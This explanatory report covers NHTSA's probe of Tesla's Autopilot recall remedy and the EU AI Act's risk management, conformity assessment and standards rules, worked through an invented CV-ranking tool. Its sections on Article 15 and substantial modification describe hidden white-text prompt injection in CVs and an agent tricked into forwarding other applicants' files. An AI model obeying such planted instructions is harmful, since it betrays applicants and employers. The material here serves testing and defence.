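| Drivers drift away from the task | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the camera | A penalty |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher (Model 3 and Model Y only) | A more visible warning |

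Most of this is a more forceful reminder to drivers to do what they were already supposed to do. Safety standards rank such information below changes to the design, and the second row of the table shows the difference. Tesla says that Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways. It could have stopped the feature from engaging elsewhere, which would have prevented that misuse for every driver, attentive or not. Owners would have lost a function they may like and use carefully, but with the stricter checks, the outcome still depends on how each driver responds.

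The optional setting in the first row is a design change that addresses crashes in which cruise control stayed on after an override had stopped the automatic steering. A warning has very little time to work in these crashes. Of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Drivers can feel the car slow down even if they are not looking at the screen. But owners of cars already on the road had to find the setting in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

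### RQ24-009: did the remedy work?

On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another, RQ24-009, into the remedy. Its opening document, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, none with a recorded injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three of the earlier patterns had recurred.

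Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because the number expected without it depends on the old crash rate and the miles driven. Suppose the updated cars had driven 500 million miles on Autopilot. If the old rate was one such crash per 12.5 million miles, 40 crashes would have been expected and the remedy may have halved them, but if it was one per 25 million, 20 would have been expected and the rate had not changed. These rates are invented. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which is needed to calculate real ones.

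Staff at NHTSA's vehicle research centre tested this more directly. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The first warning therefore came no sooner in cars that relied on the steering wheel alone, but the result does not rule out an improvement in cars whose camera can see the driver.

NHTSA also asked Tesla whether it had tested each of the remedy's five changes with human participants, and whether it had calculated what percentage of crashes each would prevent. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had done much analysis for the fix, and he questioned a remedy that does not get turned on. He had no access to Tesla's internal work, so his doubt about the analysis is only a suspicion.

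The public cannot check it either. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), and no public version exists. That response did not include the answers about the five changes or about Tesla's use of human factors research (the study of how people interact with equipment), for which NHTSA extended the deadline to 28 August 2024. The query is probably still open in late 2026, since RecallCheck's online list of cases, *NHTSA Investigations*, showed it as open in April 2026, two years after it began.

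### A test that measures the driver

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations, and installing a remedy doesn't show that it works. In a more recent case, NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into a recall of Waymo's driverless cars, which had been passing stopped school buses. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened after that date.

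Counting warnings would not be much better for Autopilot. If a new version issues fewer hands-on-wheel alerts, drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learned how lightly they can touch the wheel. Meeting a requirement such as "the car must warn a driver whose hands are off the wheel" also doesn't show that drivers are paying attention. An engineer can verify it on a parked car, and the software can pass every time while drivers keep looking at their phones.

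A requirement about behaviour would start with the result that Tesla and NHTSA both want to avoid. It might read: "Drivers using Autopilot on a highway must notice a stationary vehicle in their lane in time to avoid it." To test this, Tesla could recruit ordinary owners, not its own test drivers, and have them use Autopilot in a simulator for an hour, long enough for their attention to fade. A stopped vehicle would then come into view more than five seconds ahead. The testers would record where each driver was looking and when they braked or steered, and compare the old software with the new.

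Suppose 70 of 100 drivers react in time with the old version, and 74 of another 100 with the new one. A gap that small could easily be chance, so it wouldn't justify using the larger text as a remedy. If 95 react in time with the new version, that would indicate a real improvement. The accidental overrides need a separate test, in which the automatic steering cuts out and testers time how long drivers take to notice.

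The requirement should also limit false alarms, because owners will look for ways to silence a monitor that warns them while they are watching the road. Simulator results have to be confirmed with data from real driving, including mileage as well as crashes, because volunteers in a simulator know that they can't be hurt and that someone is observing them.

Tesla would also need to repeat the test when it changes the software. After the recall, it changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation and the period over which the car samples the driver's behaviour. NHTSA listed both changes for investigation, because an update can weaken the remedy while the records still show the car as "remedied".

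## The EU's risk management rules for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider foreseeable misuse before a system goes on sale, and to keep considering it afterwards. The main rules, in Article 9, cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so providers must treat unlawful discrimination as a harm, as they would an injury.

An AI system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products or if its intended use appears in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment. The rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In one of the draft's examples, a tool that scores CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its rankings are a primary input to their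 decisions. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk.

### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text with amendments up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a risk management system, which the provider must set up, put into practice, document and maintain. Paragraph 2 describes a process that runs throughout the life of the AI system and has four steps:

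- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring;
- (d) adopt measures to address the risks identified under (a).

Step (c) also covers misuse that nobody foresaw. Suppose an employer uses a CV-ranking tool to decide which staff to dismiss. The provider must evaluate the risk once its monitoring data reveal the practice, even if it had no reason to expect it.

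Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, an employer that pays recruiters for each vacancy they fill gives them a reason to skip CVs. The provider cannot change the pay scheme, but it can design its software to make skipping CVs harder. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements affect each other. For instance, checking a tool for discrimination may require sensitive personal data, and collecting that data creates a privacy risk.

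Under paragraph 5, the residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from a German technical association, states that Article 9 sets no priority among these measures and that the order comes from standards. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5, which reserves control measures for risks that design has not removed. Providers must also consider the knowledge and experience they can expect of deployers, so a provider should not assume that recruiters know how to interpret a score.

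Paragraphs 6 to 8 require providers to test their systems to find the most suitable measures, and to ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Providers may test in real-world conditions, but they must test before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. For the CV tool, a metric might be the share of qualified applicants who receive a low score, and a probabilistic threshold might be 95% confidence that this share is below 2%.

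Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already manage risk under other EU laws combine the two processes.

### The one mention of misuse

Article 9 mentions misuse only in step (b). Step (a) and the paragraphs on testing and vulnerable groups refer only to the intended purpose, and step (d) requires measures against the risks identified under (a). Read literally, these provisions would require a provider to estimate the risks of misuse but not to reduce them.

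The Commission's 2021 proposal was broader. It required identifying the foreseeable risks of each high-risk system, without limiting them to intended use, and required residual risk to be acceptable under foreseeable misuse too. Both passages changed during the negotiations.

The literal reading is probably wrong. Paragraph 5 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes step (b). The rule on overall residual risk also makes no exception for misuse. The Act's preamble creates no duties, but it supports a broader reading. Recital 65, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for providers to mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

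Other articles of the Act fill part of the gap. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), an analysis of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, finds that Article 13 obliges providers to tell deployers about limitations that could contribute to misuse or over-reliance. It classes eight of the twelve requirements in Article 14, on human oversight, as specific to AI. These eight address problems such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 14 also says that oversight should prevent or reduce risks when a system is misused in foreseeable ways.

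The duty to test for misuse has a weaker basis in the text. A test of the CV tool's intended purpose would check whether the best applicants reach the top of the list, but automatic rejection depends on the bottom. A tool can pick an excellent top ten and still give low scores to hundreds of suitable people, which a test of the top ten would not reveal.

Paragraph 6 requires testing for compliance with all the high-risk requirements, including that residual risk be acceptable. A provider will struggle to show that the risk from automatic rejection is acceptable if it has never measured the errors that automatic rejection would cause. A careful provider will therefore test for misuse, with thresholds set in advance. But paragraph 8 ties those thresholds to the intended purpose, so a provider that set none for misuse could argue that the Act did not require them.

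### Attacks under Article 15

Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (quoted in *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An employer that rejects applicants automatically is an authorised customer and exploits no vulnerability, so its conduct falls under Article 9. An applicant who hides white text in a CV telling the tool to rank them first is much closer to Article 15, because they have permission to submit a CV but not to give the tool instructions.

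The two problems need different tests. For hidden text, testers can run a set of manipulated CVs through the tool and measure the attack success rate. For automatic rejection, they have to find out what recruiters do with a ranking that hasn't been manipulated. A tool that ignores every hidden instruction may still lead recruiters to reject candidates without reading their CVs.

A ranking tool can also produce skewed results without an attacker or a careless employer. If many applicants polish their CVs with the same chatbot, the tool might score the chatbot's phrasing higher than that of people who write their own. The Commission's draft examples place a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs outside the high-risk category, but the ranking tool's provider still has to deal with the effect on its rankings. Article 9 covers this effect whether it is called misuse or a risk of intended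 use.

*Regulating AI Agents* considers Article 15 broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation, but finds that the article's list of vulnerabilities suits AI agents poorly. It argues that the duty to assess foreseeable misuse partly makes up for this. For example, a recruitment agent that can send email might obey hidden text in one CV and forward other applicants' files. The provider should include that danger in its risk assessment even if it is unsure which listed vulnerability the danger matches.

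### What the draft standard adds

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, turns Article 9 into a working procedure. It first covers the organisation's policy for setting acceptability criteria, the competence of its staff, its plan and its file of records. It then covers risk analysis and evaluation, testing, risk control and the overall residual risk. The last clauses cover both a review of the process and the work to be done before and after release.

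Under risk identification, the draft has one clause on the intended purpose and another on reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's identification step mentions only the intended purpose, so the draft gives providers a more explicit reason to look for misuse at the start. According to the draft's introduction, the process also covers setting acceptability criteria for conditions of foreseeable misuse.

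The testing clause covers planning tests, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting tests. It comes before the clause on risk control, which includes a part on verifying the measures. This order fits Article 9, under which testing helps the provider choose its measures.

The draft's definitions are less helpful on misuse. The draft uses the Act's definition of performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a good performance result doesn't cover automatic rejection. It also defines real-world testing by the intended purpose. But one note adds that verifying conformity includes checking that the overall residual risk is acceptable under foreseeable misuse, and another says that real-world testing can include a usability study. A usability study of a CV tool could show whether recruiters read the applications the tool ranks low.

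After release, the provider has to collect information, review it and decide what to do. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider should therefore look for discriminatory rejections in its monitoring data, even though they cause no physical damage.

The draft standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, since a single level would hardly suit both a CV tool and a medical device. But this means two providers of nearly identical CV tools could set different limits and both follow the standard. Because the standard is still a draft, following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

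### A CV-ranking tool that rejects people

Suppose a provider sells a tool that scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. The provider instructs recruiters to read every CV before rejecting anyone, but some employers reject everyone who scores below 50 without reading their CVs. The figures in this example are invented.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns Article 9 into questions for providers, one of which asks them to list the foreseeable misuse scenarios they have identified. For a system that scores applicants, one scenario would be that an employer rejects people on the score alone, so qualified applicants lose the chance of a job without anyone reading their CVs. The provider would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, since one of the Commission's draft examples describes employment agency caseworkers who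 may rely heavily on a ranking system because they have so many applications to handle.

The next step is to estimate the risk. The tool has 200 customers, each with 2,000 qualified applicants a year. Interviews and usage logs suggest that 60 of these employers, with 120,000 qualified applicants between them, reject people automatically. The tool scores 5% of those applicants below 50, so 6,000 qualified people a year are rejected without human review.

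The average hides a difference between groups. One in ten qualified applicants has taken a long career break because of illness. The tool gives 14% of this group a score below 50, compared with 4% of the others:

12,000 × 0.14 + 108,000 × 0.04 = 1,680 + 4,320 = 6,000

If recruiters at these employers read every CV and caught four errors in five, only 1,200 people would lose out. The misuse makes the harm five times as large, although the tool's scores are the same. The harm to a misjudged applicant can also build up, because the next employer may use the same tool.

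Before changing anything, the provider sets two thresholds. The first is for a test on 1,000 CVs from qualified applicants with a career break and 1,000 from qualified applicants without one. No more than 12 CVs in either group may score below 50. The limit has to be this low, at 1.2%, to give about 95% confidence that the true rate is under 2%. The second threshold is for a mock recruitment exercise with 300 applications and a deadline. Recruiters must find, on average, at least eight of ten strong CVs that the testers have placed near the bottom of the list.

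Under paragraph 5, the provider first changes the design. It corrects how the tool scores career breaks, replaces low scores with "read this CV" wherever the model is uncertain, and removes the bulk-reject button so that recruiters have to open each application before rejecting it. As a further control, it looks for employers that reject hundreds of people within minutes and contacts them. Finally, in the instructions, it states how often qualified people receive low scores and warns against automatic rejection. The warning alone would do little, because these employers reject people automatically to save reading time.

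Recital 65 does not require providers to give a system extra training specifically to address foreseeable misuse, but it encourages them to consider it. This does not exempt the provider from addressing the bias against career breaks, because that bias also harms applicants when recruiters use the tool as intended.

In the first test, 10 of the CVs without a career break and 40 of those with one score below 50. The group with career breaks fails, so the provider revises the scoring again and repeats the test with new CVs, since the developers have seen the old ones. This time the counts are 10 and 12, and both groups pass. In the mock exercise, recruiters find three of the ten strong CVs with the old version and nine with the new one. The provider also checks that drawing up a shortlist doesn't take much longer, because employers will look for a way round a tool that slows them down.

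Ten employers still reject people automatically by copying the scores into their own spreadsheets. Together they have 20,000 qualified applicants a year. At the error rates in the second test, about 200 of them would be rejected without consideration, down from 6,000. If the true rate were 2%, 400 would be.

The provider must now judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and must consider discrimination separately from the total. A low total would not have excused the earlier result for people with career breaks. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the tool on the market, as VDE notes. After release, the provider should count how often employers reject applications that nobody has opened. It will also need information from employers and complaints from applicants, because it cannot see the spreadsheets. If the number of employers that reject people automatically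 rises from 10 to 40, the estimate of 200 becomes about 800, and the provider must judge the risk again.

### When a foreseeable use becomes an intended one

The CV tool is high-risk because its provider sells it for recruitment. It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant that can also rank CVs is high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this question on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

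The European Commission's draft says that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. An interview scheduler therefore does not become high-risk merely because somebody might use it to choose between candidates. But if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not exclude a use if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

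Two office assistants with the same abilities can be classified differently if their providers present them differently. One provider forbids recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager asking the assistant to compare five candidates, so on the draft's reasoning that assistant is high-risk. The other provider says in all its material that customers must not use the assistant to select staff, and none of its examples suggests otherwise. An employer that ranks CVs with it anyway is misusing it and may take on the provider's obligations by changing the system's purpose, as in the Copilot case described earlier. The same rule would not shift responsibility for the dedicated CV tool, because it applies to systems that were not high-risk before the change.

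If ranking CVs is part of the assistant's intended purpose, Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks, adopt measures against them and test the system against thresholds. Article 9 does not apply if the provider has consistently excluded this use and the assistant has no other high-risk purpose.

This is reasonable up to a point, since a chatbot's provider can't run a full risk management programme for everything people might ask it to do. But the draft's test depends on how the provider describes the limits, and a consistent description does not stop anyone from uploading CVs. A provider could pass with careful wording even if its logs showed that thousands of employers were using the chatbot to rank applicants.

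Providers may also object that the draft goes further than the Act, which defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies. The draft bases the purpose partly on what the provider has failed to exclude. The Commission's best answer is that a provider who calls a system "suitable for any office task" has specified a purpose that includes selecting staff, because that is an office task.

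### How much foresight, and how much risk

The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable" or "acceptable", and legal scholars disagree about both. The 2021 proposal referred to known and "foreseeable" risks, and legislators later added "reasonably". Some scholars interpret the word through the law of negligence, which asks what a careful person would have anticipated. On an economic version of this view, a provider should keep looking for risks as long as another search is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. Under another proposal, the effort should grow with the possible harm, so a provider could almost never call a catastrophe unforeseeable.

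These approaches differ less than they seem to if the economic calculation includes severity. Suppose a study of recruiters costs €50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the provider could then fix. If the problem would cause €200,000 of harm, the expected benefit is €20,000 and the study is not worth its cost. At €2 million of harm, the expected benefit is €200,000 and the provider should do the study. The approaches differ more when nobody can reasonably estimate the chance of finding a problem, which is common for new kinds of misuse.

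Hindsight also tends to make a harmful incident seem more predictable than it was, so a court may blame a provider for missing something that seemed remote at the time. One suggested remedy comes from company law, where courts often decline to second-guess a business decision if the managers acted in good faith and on adequate information. A court would similarly examine how the provider looked for misuse and give less weight to the outcome, which would protect a provider that had studied recruiters carefully and still missed something. But unlike shareholders, who choose to invest in a company whose managers take risks on their behalf, job applicants do not choose the tool that ranks them. Reviewing the process could also reward a provider for thoroughly documenting a poor test.

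The dispute over "acceptable" concerns when a provider may stop reducing risk. On a cost-benefit reading, it may stop when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* instead links the Act to the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a control costs €90,000 a year and prevents €60,000 of harm, the cost-benefit reading would let the provider leave it out. The stricter principle would probably require it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

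The wording of Article 9 does not clearly support either side. The legislators dropped a requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible", which supporters of cost-benefit analysis take as a sign that cost now matters. But the final text requires risk reduction through design "as far as technically feasible". That phrase fits the stricter principle better, at least for design measures, because an expensive measure can still be technically feasible.

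Scholars also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can justify a higher risk. EU law on medical devices explicitly provides for weighing risks against benefits, but Article 9 does not. Some conclude that providers may not weigh them. Others answer that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims, and that a risk worth taking in a medical device may not be worth taking in a system that calculates bonuses. This disagreement affects whether the CV tool's provider may defend the 200 unconsidered rejections on the grounds that tired recruiters would have overlooked more people without the tool.

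There is a good case for leaving the terms open. High-risk systems differ too much for a single limit, and measures that reduce one risk can increase another. A fixed number could also become outdated, whereas an open standard can become stricter as methods improve.

The argument against this approach is that it lets providers judge their own products. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's risk categories as the result of an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission. They decided that recruitment tools need controls, but the company that profits from a particular tool decides how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. That company can choose a fairness measure on which its tool does well and omit those on which it does badly. The approach can also hurt an honest provider, which may learn only after an incident that a regulator considers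 the limit it set too high.

The objection applies more strongly to providers' freedom to choose their measures than to the lack of a common numerical limit. Regulators could let providers set their own limits and still require them to set thresholds for each foreseeable misuse before testing, report results for each affected group, and explain any measure they left out. Article 9 already requires thresholds in advance for the intended purpose. If that rule also covered misuse, the CV tool's provider would still decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, but would have to do so before seeing the test results.

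## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A high-risk system must pass a check against the Act's requirements, including those on foreseeable misuse, before it goes on sale in the EU. For most of these systems, the provider does the check itself. The company behind the CV-ranking tool would examine its own test results, sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE marking on the product and register it in an EU database. No outsider would see the error rates for applicants with career breaks unless an authority asked for them.

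### Which systems take which route

Article 43 sets the procedure, which depends on the kind of system. For systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider follows internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Under internal control, which Annex VI describes, the provider first checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on) satisfies Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it confirms that the development process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

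The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits and emotion recognition. A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts). Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, acts as the notified body.

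Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of verifying conformity have failed. This restriction matters more for faults hidden in the model's training than for jailbreaks, which testers can try through the ordinary interface.

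Regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added the quality management system to that assessment. Notified bodies that already work under product law may also assess the AI requirements if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A product that also appears in Annex III takes the product route. Machinery no longer takes that route, because the legislators moved its AI requirements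 into the machinery rules.

### Where the misuse tests appear

The provider and the notified body both work from the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The evidence about misuse of the CV tool would be spread across several parts of this documentation.

| Part of Annex IV | What the provider must describe | An entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Point 2(g) | Test procedures, data and metrics, with dated and signed reports | Scores for qualified applicants with and without career breaks, including the failed first test |
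| Point 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | How the tool handles hidden text in CVs |
| Point 5 | The risk management system | Automatic rejection as a misuse scenario, and the residual risk |
| Point 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | Removal of the bulk-reject button |
| Point 9 | Post-market monitoring, including the plan | Counts of applications that employers reject unopened |

Annex IV has no separate heading for misuse. Point 3 covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, but in view of the intended purpose. A provider could therefore file thorough accuracy tests and one thin paragraph about automatic rejection, and an examiner checking each heading would still find something under it. A better method is to look for a matching test report for every misuse scenario in the risk file.

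An employer that becomes a provider by turning an office assistant into a recruitment tool needs this evidence itself. The amended Act requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer has to assess the assistant without the original provider's misuse findings or give up the plan.

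### With and without a harmonised standard

A finished standard has no special legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, Commission officials first check whether the standard fits the law and the original request. If it does, the Commission publishes the reference, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. An authority can still challenge a system that follows the standard, but it must explain what is wrong with the system. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to the standard itself.

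A provider may still sell its system without a cited standard, but the consequences depend on the assessment route. The CV tool's provider still assesses itself, without a notified body. It must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation and argue that they satisfy the law, and it cannot rely on a presumption of conformity if a regulator disagrees. A company selling face recognition can no longer choose internal control and must use a notified body, unless common specifications are available. A device maker may also lose its option to do without a notified body.

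The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires them to use clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. Both requirements are difficult to meet for misuse. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk, and human red teamers rarely repeat an attack exactly. A fixed corpus of attacks is reproducible, but a provider can train its system on it, and it will not include new attacks.

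### Missed deadlines and the postponement

According to the European Parliament's online timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards organisations, missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, but rejected it for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's.

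In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one of these measures, a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development when the Parliament updated its timeline on 21 October.

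It is unclear whether the Official Journal has cited EN 18286. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" in June, before it was published. The Parliament's timeline mentions its publication but no citation. A provider should check the Official Journal for the reference before relying on the standard.

Even if EN 18286 were cited, it would help only with the quality management system. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, and the October 2025 draft has clauses on validation, changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The draft defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure and preventing its recurrence, so a provider that only blocked the exact words of one attack would not meet this definition. But a company can have an excellent procedure for recording misuse tests and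 still choose poor tests. EN 18286 also cannot allow a face recognition company to choose internal control, because that option depends on standards for the requirements on the AI system itself.

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules, citing the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original general application date was 2 August 2026. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026, after a parliamentary vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June, but the Parliament's timeline lists its adoption as 29 May.

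The extra time may not be enough to produce every standard. The Commission can adopt common specifications instead, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help a provider decide what to test, but only a cited standard or a common specification creates a presumption of conformity.

### The Ombudsman's request for more openness

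The committee that writes the standards must decide more than engineering questions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* refers to "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems. One such choice is whether the provider of a recruitment tool must test how tired recruiters respond to a low score, which a standard could settle for the whole market.

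Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about how the committee makes these choices. Its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that delegating AI policy to a private body was "deeply problematic". The group wanted the committee's experts to disclose their affiliations, consultants to name their clients, and the organisations to publish minutes and working documents.

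The Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity, which seven of its officials follow as observers. It had no documents showing who employed the experts, and it argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the organisations' commercial interests. To answer the charge that industry dominates, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey doesn't show who writes the text, and its figure combines four quite different groups. An "independent" expert may also have industry clients, and whether any do is one of the things the complainant wanted to know.

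A 2024 Court of Justice judgment gave the public a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court took no position on access to minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

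There is a reasonable case for keeping some discussions private, since experts may describe attacks that still work, but that doesn't justify concealing who employs them. If a company's employee argues against a costly misuse test, others should be able to find out that the company would have had to pay for it.

### Misuse findings after the assessment

A conformity assessment examines particular versions of a system and its documentation, but users keep finding new ways to misuse the system. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect and analyse data throughout the system's life and to check that it still complies. The provider's plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation, so whoever carries out the assessment can check in advance whether the provider will look for misuse. Legislators dropped a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission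 must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

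Reports go to the national authority in the country where the incident happened, or to the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission consulted on draft reporting guidance until 7 November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

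The provider must also investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider that wants to install a filter quickly should therefore keep a copy of the old version and its logs.

Most misuse findings will never reach an authority through serious-incident reporting. If a red team gets the CV tool to rank a fake applicant first, nobody has been harmed, so there is no serious incident to report. The finding goes into the provider's own records, which an authority will see only on request. The provider should therefore specify in its monitoring plan which findings lead to a new standing requirement and who decides.

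### Does a new filter require a new assessment?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A CV tool that starts to recommend dismissals has a new purpose and clearly needs a new assessment. It is less clear whether a change to the system's safeguards needs one.

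Suppose applicants start using hidden white text to manipulate the CV tool, and the provider adds a filter that removes invisible text before scoring. The tool's purpose is the same, so whether it needs a new assessment depends on whether the filter affects compliance. The more sensible test is whether the change could cause the system to fail a requirement. If "affects" included improvements, almost every useful safeguard would require a new assessment, and providers would have a reason to delay repairs. Recital 128 is less reassuring because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, and a provider cannot rule that out without testing.

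In this invented example, the provider tests the filter on 500 manipulated CVs, and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 1%. It also tests 2,000 ordinary CVs, and their scores do not change. The provider has a good argument that the filter is not a substantial modification.

Now suppose the filter rejects any CV that contains hidden text. Some accessible templates include invisible descriptions for screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people. The filter rejects 4 of 1,000 ordinary CVs (0.4%) but 36 of 300 made with these templates (12%). It stops the attack equally well but also shuts out applicants who may be disabled. This version affects compliance under any interpretation, so the provider should redesign it or carry out a new assessment.

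Providers can reduce the uncertainty by planning for changes. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption does not cover a filter that engineers write by hand, but the definition of substantial modification also excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw or planned. The CV tool's plan could allow new filters on incoming text if they do not change the scoring model and they pass specified tests for attack success and false rejections, with separate results for disabled applicants. A promise to "add safeguards as needed" would be too vague to assess. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which should cover how specific such a plan must be.

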